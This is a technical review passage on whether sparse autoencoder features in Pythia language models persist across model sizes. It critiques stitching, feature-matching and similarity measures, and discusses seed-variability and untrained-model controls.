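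Without further training, the SAE transferred from Pythia-70M works poorly in Pythia-160M. It leaves 52% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained, compared with 17% for the original SAE in Pythia-70M. Replacing the activations with its reconstructions raises the model's loss by 2.16, compared with 0.36 for the original. Chen and colleagues partly attribute this to the rank limit, but their stitching results suggest that the limit contributes little, because translating Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-70M and back passes through the same 512 dimensions and raises the loss by only 0.15. Most of the damage probably comes from applying the SAE to translated activations, which differ from those it was trained to reconstruct. The poor scores are therefore weak evidence that the larger model lacks the features.

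### A head start in training

The carried SAE is more useful as a starting point. When Chen and colleagues continued training it on Pythia-160M, it explained about 90% of the variance after 30–50% less computation than an SAE that started from random weights. This comparison includes the computation for the stitch, which is about 1% of a full SAE training run, but not the computation for the small model's SAE. They estimate that a full run takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations for Pythia-70M and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for Pythia-160M, so even a 50% saving on the large SAE is less than the computation needed to train the small one. The method therefore saves computation only for someone who wants both SAEs or already has the small one.

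The features also rotated less during this training than features that started in random directions, possibly because they were already close to features of the larger model. Another possible explanation is that training could settle near wherever it starts, because many different dictionaries may fit the same activations about equally well. In support of this, SAEs trained on one model with different seeds learn partly different features. A useful control would start from random directions within the same 512-dimensional subspace. If that saved as much computation, the savings would come from the choice of subspace rather than from the individual features.

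### Probes for particular distinctions

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. For each of eight yes-or-no classification tasks, Chen and colleagues chose between 1 and 50 SAE features from Pythia-70M, taking those whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then transferred these features to Pythia-160M.

Probes retrained on the transferred features did almost as well as probes trained on features from Pythia-160M's own SAE. Probes that kept their weights from the small model beat randomly chosen features on most tasks, but did poorly at recognising programming languages and natural languages. When Pythia-160M's activations were translated into Pythia-70M's activation space, a probe trained on Pythia-70M's full activations was about as accurate on them as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

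The task results are better evidence of persistence than the reconstruction scores, because each task tests a specific distinction. They still show only that the information is present in both models, not that either model uses it. Some tasks may also be solvable from individual words.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probing to single neurons in Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but the pattern varied by feature. Some features kept a dedicated neuron, some gained one only in larger models, and others split into finer features with separate neurons. The splits fit Brill's lattice account, in which larger models draw finer distinctions within known clusters. Because each size was trained only once, a neuron that appears at only one size could be an accident of that run.

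### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues also asked which kinds of features transfer best. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and changing the meaning. They called a feature structural if it fired somewhere in all six versions, and semantic if it didn't. In Pythia-70M, structural features include one for nouns after "the" and one for the token after "and" in a list. Semantic features include one for geometric concepts.

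Chen and colleagues scored transfer by how a feature affects the prediction of the next token. For each token of text, they multiplied the feature's activation by its weight for the token that actually came next, then correlated these products between the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features mostly transferred either very well or hardly at all. The pattern is clearest in GPT-2 and somewhat similar in Pythia. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, while the structural part stays much the same.

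How often a feature fires could explain much of this. A feature that fires at random on 10% of tokens will fire in all six versions of a 20-token sentence 46% of the time. One that fires on 1% of tokens will almost never do so. The test therefore tends to label common features structural and rare ones semantic. Chen and colleagues point out that the stitch also favours common features, because errors on them add more to the squared error that training minimises.

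Their experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models suggest the same thing. They found a direction in the 2B model that makes it answer in a given language and translated it to the 9B model. The translated direction produced German 83% of the time, nearly matching the 85% for a direction found in the 9B model. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Languages more common in web text generally transferred better. A fair test in Pythia would compare structural and semantic features that fire equally often.

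The suggestion about extra dimensions also needs a test that starts from the larger model, because features carried over from the smaller model can't show what is in the 256 directions that the stitch leaves out. Training an SAE on Pythia-160M and examining the features that lie mostly in those directions would show whether they represent specific meanings.

### Matching features by when they fire

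Matching doesn't require a map between residual streams. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs with 32,768 features each from Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. They used these steps:

1. Run both models on the same 30,000 tokens of web text.
2. Pair each feature in the small model with the feature in the large model whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
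3. Drop pairs whose strongest activations are on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and pairs that share none of their top five tokens.
4. Where several features chose the same partner, drop those pairs as well.
5. Compare how the remaining features are arranged in the two models.

Choosing the highest correlation from so many candidates can produce matches by chance. Suppose every feature fires on three random tokens out of 30,000. A given feature would then share at least one token with about ten of the 32,768 candidates. If the activations are equally strong, one shared token gives a correlation of about 0.33. Lan and colleagues drop only pairs below 0.1, so these matches would remain. They would also pass a requirement that the pair share a top token, because the token shared by chance would count. Correlating the same pairs on new text would expose most of them.

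Only 10–30% of pairs, and typically about 20%, passed the filters, so the comparison leaves out most of the features. The percentage also depends on how well the SAEs were trained. When Lan and colleagues used their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens instead of about 8 billion, only 2–4% of pairs passed. The 20% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of Pythia-70M's features that persist in Pythia-160M.

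### Two measures of arrangement

Lan and colleagues then asked whether matched features have similar relations to one another in the two models. For $n$ matched pairs, they put the feature directions from the small model's SAE in a table $X$ with $n$ rows and 512 columns, and the matching directions from the larger model's SAE in a table $Y$ with $n$ rows and 768 columns. They compared the tables with two measures that don't change when either space is rotated.

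Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) starts by decomposing each table and keeping the $k$ patterns that account for most of its variation:

$$X = U_X S_X V_X^T, \qquad Y = U_Y S_Y V_Y^T.$$

It then looks for the combinations $a$ and $b$ of those patterns that agree best across the pairs:

$$\rho = \max_{a,b}\ \text{corr}\big(U_{X,k}\,a,\ U_{Y,k}\,b\big).$$

The score is the average of the highest correlations this procedure finds. It is 1 if each chosen pattern in one model is a linear function of the patterns in the other.

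Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. It computes the distance between every two features within each model and then correlates the two lists of distances:

$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2, \qquad \text{RSA} = \text{Spearman}\big(D(X), D(Y)\big).$$

Spearman correlation uses only the order of the distances. If "January" is closer to "July" than to "river" in both models, and "July" and "river" are furthest apart in both, the correlation for those three features is 1, even if the distances themselves differ between the models.

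As a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs and recomputed the scores. The real pairs scored significantly higher for almost all combinations of layers after the first. Layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-70M were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of Pythia-160M, and the small model's last layer was most similar to the large model's later layers. This is some evidence that layers at similar relative depths correspond. The RSA scores were much lower than the SVCCA scores. Features with matching activations also weren't always arranged similarly, since a group of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

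Some of the highest scores came from groups of features related to one concept. The table shows these scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M. The last column is the difference between the score and the shuffled score, divided by 1 minus the shuffled score.

| Concept | Feature pairs | SVCCA | Shuffled pairs | Gain over shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
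| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The real scores are far above the shuffled ones, so the pairing contains information. But judging from the shuffled scores, SVCCA seems to have measured less than its definition implies. If $n$ pairs of numbers are unrelated, their correlation has an average size of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.05 for 228 pairs, 0.12 for 46 and 0.16 for 24. These values are close to the shuffled scores in the table. Averaging over several patterns would give higher shuffled scores, so the published scores probably rest on a single pattern from each model. If so, the 0.83 for emotions means that 24 features fall in a similar order along one direction, which is much weaker than a match between two whole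 subspaces. Relying on a single pattern would also help explain why RSA, which uses every dimension, gives lower scores.

The shuffled baseline doesn't control for vocabulary either. The models were trained on the same text, so the embeddings of "Monday" and "Tuesday" are probably close together in both. Features that fire on those words could inherit this arrangement. Computing SVCCA and RSA on the two models' token embeddings for the same words would show how much similarity the SAE features add.

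### Subject features that seem to appear at 410M

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report a much sharper change with size. They trained an SAE on Pythia-12B's activations at the end of each of 26,074 exam-style questions, in subjects such as physics, law and history. They had a language model label the features, kept the labels that best predicted when a feature would fire, and then looked for these features in the nine smaller models.

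To do so, they rotated each smaller model's activations $X_m$ into Pythia-12B's space:

$$W_m^* = \underset{WW^T = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert X_m W - X_{12B} \rVert_F.$$

A rotation is less flexible than a stitch because it can't stretch, squash or shift the activations. It preserves the distances and angles between the smaller model's activations, so a good fit is harder to get through the flexibility of the mapping alone.

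Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5% of the labelled features. Pythia-410M activated about 95%, and the larger models came close to 100%. Activation rose sharply at the same model size for most subjects, although business features stabilised only above 1B parameters. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that storing such concepts requires roughly the capacity of Pythia-410M.

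Features for physics, law and history all appear between 160M and 410M. The quantization model predicts that they would appear at different sizes, because the subjects differ in how common they are in the Pile. A common cause in the method is therefore at least as likely as a real change in the models. One possible cause is the SAE, which allows only one active feature per question. If a rotated activation is slightly off, the same few features can be selected for every question, even when the activations still differ by subject. Another is the quality of the rotation. One check correlated the angles between questions in each model with those in Pythia-12B. The correlation was only 0.34 for Pythia-14M and rose sharply from 410M onwards, the same size at which the features appeared.

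The results over training also suggest that an SAE can miss features that are present. Within Pythia-12B, the share of active features fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. The model is unlikely to have forgotten and relearned that much about the subjects. More likely, the directions moved and the SAE, which Sawmya and colleagues had trained on the final checkpoint, missed them. Similarly, SAEs trained on middle layers of Pythia-12B fired mostly near their own layer. If an SAE can miss features at another layer or checkpoint of the same model, its failure to fire in Pythia-160M is weak evidence that the features are absent there. Training probes for each subject directly on Pythia-160M would be a better test.

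### Geometry organised for prediction

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Weilun Xu, May 2026) draws a different contrast between small and large models. Xu tested whether the distances between activations at a layer more strongly reflect the directions that the unembedding reads than random sets of directions of the same size. At their best layers, the models scored 9 to 24 standard deviations above random.

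In the later layers, the alignment declined during training in Pythia models up to 1,024 wide (70M, 160M and 410M) but lasted in models at least 2,048 wide (1B to 6.9B). Xu traces the decline to a few dominant directions that turn away from what the unembedding reads. Removing those directions restored the alignment, so the structure was still present but hidden.

Differences in layer count, head count or learning rate can't explain the split on their own. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B are on opposite sides of it despite having the same number of layers and heads, and so are Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B despite having the same learning rate. The late decline in accuracy that van der Wal and colleagues found affects only models up to 160M, so it doesn't account for 410M. Width is therefore the most plausible cause, although the evidence is one training run at each of seven sizes. *Disentangling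 Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that the effective rank of the unembedding, roughly the number of directions it makes real use of, depends on training settings such as batch size. The Pythia models share a batch size, but other model families may not, so comparisons between families need caution.

Whether models of different sizes appear to differ also depends on the property measured. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), tracked the effective rank of activations and found the same three phases of training in Pythia models from 160M to 12B. Xu notes that such measures do not detect the split.

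The choice of layers can also create a contrast between model sizes. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) found that SAE features in layer 11 of Pythia-160M come to point along directions the unembedding reads, while those in layer 11 of Pythia-410M don't. But layer 11 is the last layer of the smaller model and halfway up the larger one. The last layer of Pythia-410M shows the same effect, so relative depth explains at least this part of the difference.

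Xu has since revised the paper heavily. The November 2026 version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studies only the final hidden state, and its main text no longer reports the split between small and large models. The split should therefore count as preliminary.

The revised paper also gives a reason to be careful with distances, since a small change in a model's scores can affect its prediction more than a large one. If a model is undecided between "cup" and "glass", a small change to the difference between their scores can decide the prediction, while a larger but equal change to both scores leaves the choice as it was. Xu changed final hidden states along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, but they replaced the model's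 top choice in 25–48% of passages, compared with 10–29% for the random changes. On average, they also altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. This held in all seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B.

Xu did not test earlier layers. If the same is true there, a stitch could have a small squared error and still lose the information that determines the prediction. A high score on a distance-based similarity measure would not be enough to show that this information survives, so it is important that Chen and colleagues measured the loss of the combined models.

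### Calibrating similarity scores

How similar Pythia-14M and Pythia-12B appear depends on the measure. Sawmya and colleagues found a score above 0.90 using linear CKA, which compares the dot products between examples in each model, but the correlation of angles was 0.34. Although they present both figures as checks on the rotation, the figures compare the original activations, because a rotation changes neither dot products nor angles.

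One reason for such disagreement is that models can share broad distinctions without agreeing on fine ones. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between language models on web text was about 0.53 over all pairs of inputs but only about 0.10 within the closest 0.5% of inputs. Even that closest range is broader than a typical cluster in Gordon and colleagues' work, which contains 0.13% of their examples on average. A high global score between two Pythia sizes is therefore weak evidence that the clusters persist. Gröger and colleagues found that agreement about near neighbours survived calibration, which is consistent with the low local figure because weak agreement can still exceed chance.

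A linear map fitted to activations from a wider model will appear to explain more variance by chance. If a researcher uses 10,000 examples to fit a map from activations to unrelated numbers, it will appear to explain about 1.3% of the variance in those examples when the activations have 128 dimensions, and about 20% when they have 2,048. Comparisons with wider models could therefore seem to reveal more shared structure even when there is none. Chen and colleagues tested their stitches on new examples, which removes this bias.

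Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M have 72 possible pairs, while Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have 576. The best of 576 noisy scores will tend to be higher than the best of 72, even if the models are no more alike.

Comparing scores with a baseline from shuffled examples can correct for both effects, as long as the baseline includes every choice the researcher made. For each pair of models, a researcher would shuffle which activation in one model goes with which in the other, compute the scores for all pairs of layers, and keep the highest. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score gets by chance at those widths and depths. For matched SAE features, each repetition should also redo the search for the most correlated partner and the filtering. Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs only after those steps, so their baseline doesn't account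 for any increase in the scores due to the search.

A token-matched baseline, which swaps activations only between examples that end in the same token, would be stricter. If the score for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M stayed above it, the similarity between the models' features would reflect context as well as vocabulary.

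## Control experiments with retrained and untrained models

If Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M shared 30% of their features, that number would be hard to interpret alone, because retraining the 70M model with a different seed would also change some of its features. The text and the architecture may also produce some matches without any learning. A claim of persistence therefore needs two controls, both missing from the cluster test: a measure of how much the structure varies between training runs of one model size, and a measure of how much of it appears in untrained models.

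### Ten training runs at each size

PolyPythias, the set of retrained models from van der Wal and colleagues, adds 45 runs, nine at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, for a total of 50 with the originals. Each new seed changes the initial weights and the data order. It also changes the training sequences themselves, because the code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences. A difference between two runs could therefore come from either the initial weights or the data.

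Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests varies little between seeds, but individual answers vary more. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

From about step 10,000, models that differed only in seed agreed with a kappa of about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as with random guesses among four options, these models gave the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two models of different sizes that agree this often would differ no more than two runs of the same size.

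Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven language tasks, such as recognising parts of speech, and tracked three measures of the results through training. The curves for different model sizes had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99, and they conclude that trends in small models reliably predict those in larger ones. This is good evidence about timing, but weaker evidence that the models represent the information in the same way. Each correlation pools all tasks and checkpoints, so it will be high if learning starts at the same step and the same tasks are easy at every size.

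Two of the ten 410M runs failed, with loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy. No run at the smaller sizes was a comparable outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues characterised the failures using a hidden Markov model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states based on weight statistics. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers returned to earlier ones. States fitted to the 31M, 70M or 160M models also distinguished the 410M outliers, and accounted for at least 96% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten 410M runs. States fitted to the 14M model accounted for only 18%. The high percentages mostly reflect the difference between the two failed runs and the other eight, so they provide little information about differences between normal runs.

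A researcher who happened to compare Pythia-160M with one of the two outliers could mistake the effects of an unstable training run for effects of size. There are no retrained models of 1B parameters or more to check against.

### Heads that attend to the preceding token

Trott used the retrained models to study "1-back" heads, the previous-token heads that induction heads depend on. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's score is

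$$\frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1},$$

where $a_i$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from token $i$ to the token before it. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones would score about 0.14 on a 20-token sentence, so that is roughly the level to expect without learning.

Trott computed this score on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints, for nine seeds each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M models, and followed the highest-scoring head in each model. In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared between about steps 512 and 2,000. A curve that predicts the highest score from the training step, without using model size or seed, accounts for 95% of the variance ($R^2$ = 0.95).

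Trott also compares models of the same size with each other, which is needed to support a claim of persistence. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes, so size makes a small difference. In larger models, 1-back attention developed slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

The number of heads could explain part of this difference. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384, and the best of 384 will tend to score higher and cross any threshold sooner than the best of 24, even if the heads are no better on average. Repeatedly drawing 24 random heads from the 410M model and taking the best of each draw would show how much of the difference remains when the number of heads is equal.

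The heads' positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, the heads showed only some tendency to form in the middle layers. If a head is in layer 3 of one model and layer 4 of a larger one, the difference could therefore be due to the seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether the models' predictions depend on these heads.

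### Different features from the same activations

Features can also differ between two SAEs trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both SAEs and varied only the initial weights.

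To compare the two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one with exactly one feature in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions, which detect features, and once with the decoder directions, which are used to reconstruct the model's activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard.

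Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each were absent from the other eight. If each SAE had an independent 42% chance of finding any given feature, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features recur reliably and others hardly at all.

Some features that don't recur are still interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicts when it fires. The feature matched to it in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A single SAE can therefore lack an interpretable feature that another SAE has for the same model.

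The sharing rate also depends on how researchers train the SAEs. It falls when an SAE has more features or allows more of them to be active at once, and rises with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty, which discourages large activations, share more features than TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token. In Llama 3 8B the rate was 30%, but that SAE had four times as many features, so the lower rate may not be due to the model's size.

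### Why the most important features can be the least stable

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a specific cause for some of this instability. They ranked features by importance, measured by how much the model's loss rises when a feature is set to zero. They counted a feature as matched if any feature in another seed's SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own, a looser definition than Paulo and Belrose's. In the middle of Pythia-1.4B, about 63% of features had a match, but only 6% of the 50 most important ones did.

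The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few tokens. In the middle of Pythia-1.4B, they put about 96% of the variance along a single direction $v$. An SAE can reconstruct a signal of size $a$ along $v$ with one feature that points in that direction. It can also use two features that point only partly along it:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-).$$

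Here $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to $v$, because the two contributions along $u$ cancel. At $\theta = 60°$, each feature has an activation of $a$. TopK limits the number of active features but not their strength, so within that limit it does not favor the single feature over the pair. SAEs with different seeds therefore learn different pairs, or larger groups that work the same way. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves $0.87a$ along $u$ uncancelled, which can damage the model's predictions and make the feature look important.

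Delisle and Tan fixed this by removing the $v$ part of each activation before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. The table shows the percentage of features with a match in another seed's SAE.

| Model | All features, standard SAE | Top 50, standard SAE | All features, $v$ removed | Top 50, $v$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 46.5 | 83.0 |
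| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 58.7 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 61.1 | 95.5 |

With standard SAEs, the most important features seem to become less stable as Pythia grows, but with $v$ removed they become more stable. Following the top features of a small model into a larger one could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the effect of size. Removing $v$ hardly changes the rate for all features, so massive activations don't explain most of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found.

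Adding an L1 penalty works too, because using two partly aligned features takes more total activation than using one aligned feature. In Pythia-1.4B, a moderate penalty raised the overlap between two SAEs' top 50 features from 10% to 94%. The corrected ranking also selects more useful features. When Delisle and Tan tried to flip the model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top features, their success rate rose from 0% to 37.5%.

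The effect depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, $v$ accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features were shared without any correction. Comparing the last layer of one model with a middle layer of another could therefore show a large difference in stability unrelated to model size. Massive activations also make reconstructions look better than they are. One set of SAEs for Pythia-1.4B left 0.9% of the total variance unexplained, but 23% of the variance outside $v$.

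### Crowded features, sparsity and training data

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked within a single SAE for signs that a feature would not recur in a second one. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels, and called a feature stable if it had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with a feature in each of the other two SAEs at that level. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and only 3% with $k = 256$.

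The best single predictor of stability was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding identifies the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. Crowded features recurred more, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be the stable ones, reasoning that every SAE would have to find them.

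Lim and colleagues tested whether crowding predicts stability only because a crowded region offers more directions to match by accident. They randomly rotated the other SAE's directions, which keeps the crowding but destroys any real correspondence. No rotated pair reached a cosine of 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which features matched best. Real matches also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

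A classifier that combines crowding with five other statistics also works across sizes. Trained on Pythia-70M, it ranked the stable feature higher 85% of the time in Pythia-160M and 82% in Pythia-410M, almost as well as classifiers trained on those models. Similar kinds of features therefore recur at each size, but they may not be the same features. The classifier could help a researcher choose which features from a small model to look for in a larger one.

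The sharp drop at $k = 256$ also matters for comparisons between model sizes. Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 dimensions, so $k = 256$ allows one active feature for every two dimensions. Setting $k = 64$ would give the same ratio in Pythia-14M, but only one active feature for every 32 dimensions in Pythia-1.4B. Using the same $k$ for both models could therefore make the smaller model's features look unstable for a reason unrelated to what it has learned.

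The amount of training text also has a large effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even with little text, reconstruction was close to the reference. But in one SAE type for Google's Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict one-to-one match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Lim and colleagues saw the same trend in Pythia-70M. Among features that were either clearly stable or clearly unstable, the stable share rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. So even when SAEs reconstruct well at two model sizes, the features of either one may still change with more training text.

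### The same-size rate beside the cross-size rate

The published rates use different definitions, so they can't be compared directly:

| Study | Where the SAE was trained | What counts as shared | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output, 32,768 features | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Delisle and Tan | Pythia-160M, residual stream, 3,072 features | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with any feature | 49% |
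| Delisle and Tan | Pythia-1.4B, residual stream, 8,192 features | The same | 63% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream, 8,192 features | The same, in both of two other SAEs | 64% |

None of these definitions works across model sizes, so a researcher who matches features by when they fire would have to measure the same-size rate in that way too. The following numbers are invented to show why:

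| Comparison (invented numbers) | Features matched |
|---|---|
| Two SAEs trained on one Pythia-160M model | 40% |
| SAEs from two 160M models with different seeds | 32% |
| SAEs from a 70M and a 160M model | 30% |
| The 70M and 160M models, with the examples shuffled | 2% |

Two SAEs trained on the same model match on only 40% of their features. Retraining the model lowers the match rate to 32%, and changing its size as well lowers it to 30%. Most of the mismatch between models of different sizes therefore arises even without a change in size. After subtracting the 2% expected by chance from both rates, the cross-size rate is 28/30, or 93%, of the same-size rate, so size makes little difference. If retrained models of the same size instead matched on 60% of their features, the same 30% would be only 28/58, or 48%, of the same-size rate, and size would matter a great deal.

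The comparison is fair only if all the SAEs are equally well trained and have the same number of features. The same-size rate should also be measured at both model sizes, since results may vary more at one size than at the other. PolyPythias contains the models needed for this up to 410M parameters. For larger models, a researcher can train several SAEs on one model but can't measure how much retraining would change the model.

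Matching two features by direction also doesn't show whether they do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in image models by removing a feature, separately removing its match from another SAE, and comparing the changes in the output. In three settings, 12% to 70% of matched pairs had nearly the same effect. No pairs did when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

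A cosine of 0.7 is loose by Li's formula. Even if two features with that cosine always fire together and equally strongly, the squared difference between their contributions to the activations is $2 - 2 \times 0.7 = 0.6$ times the squared size of either contribution. Li's limit was 0.25, which would require a cosine of at least 0.875. The experiment would need repeating in Pythia, but the formula applies to any SAE whose decoder directions have length 1.

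### Readable features in untrained models

Features that recur in every seed could still reflect the text more than anything a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this in Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

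| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Initial random values | Initial random values |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | The same |
| Randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

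Heap and colleagues then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. Next, they gave the model passages with certain tokens marked and had it use the description to judge whether those were the tokens on which the feature fires. If it does this well, the description predicts the feature's behaviour.

In Pythia-70M, the randomised versions scored relatively low, but their gap with the trained version narrowed in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. If a study used these scores to show that features stay interpretable as Pythia grows, it would be relying on a measure that separates trained from randomised models least well at the largest sizes. Part of the narrowing may be due to the size of the SAEs, which had 32,768 features at 70M and 262,144 at 6.9B. Heap and colleagues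 suggest that larger SAEs learn more specific features, which are easier to describe.

An untrained network can produce readable features because it still gives each token a consistent vector. One feature in an untrained Pythia-6.9B fires on "trainers", and another on "papers". Random weights don't necessarily destroy such patterns. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has the same sparse coefficients $z$ on new directions. In toy experiments, random networks sometimes made their input look sparser. The noise control removes the consistency by giving the same word a different vector each time it appears.

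### Measures that separate trained from untrained models

One measure in Heap and colleagues' experiments did separate the two. It asks how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as later layers combined more context. In randomised models, it tended to stay low because their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

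The trained model stood out for having some features that respond to many different tokens (high entropy) and still fit their descriptions. High entropy alone is not enough, since the noise control had it too. Features with both properties are the most worth comparing across Pythia sizes, because neither a shared token nor random activity easily explains them.

Heap and colleagues criticize the use of average scores as evidence, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They cite earlier work in which a random baseline scored clearly lower. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found lower explanation scores for the random baseline in a one-layer transformer, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that useful concepts are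 often sparse in language input but need not be sparse in board game input. Chess may therefore be an easier case for telling learned structure from inherited structure.

Attention is also easier to test. Trott's early checkpoints work as an untrained control, because strong 1-back attention appears only after several hundred training steps. Unlike an average explanation score, 1-back attention clearly changes with training at every model size tested.

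### SAEs with random parts

A related control keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one baseline and the encoder in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

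| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Best-performing baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |

These similar scores are weaker evidence against SAEs than they may seem, because a direction at the 0.8 limit can have 36% of its squared length outside its random starting direction, and the soft-frozen SAE also learned its encoder freely. The fully frozen versions did much worse on some measures, explaining only 58% to 60% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

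Some tests separate learned directions from random ones. Two SAEs with different random decoders would share almost no directions, so they would fail the seed comparison that many trained features pass. Li's comparison of the effects of removing features also rejected every pair with a random decoder. But neither test would necessarily reject features from an untrained Pythia model. Two SAEs trained on that model could both find its "papers" feature, and removing either version could have the same effect.

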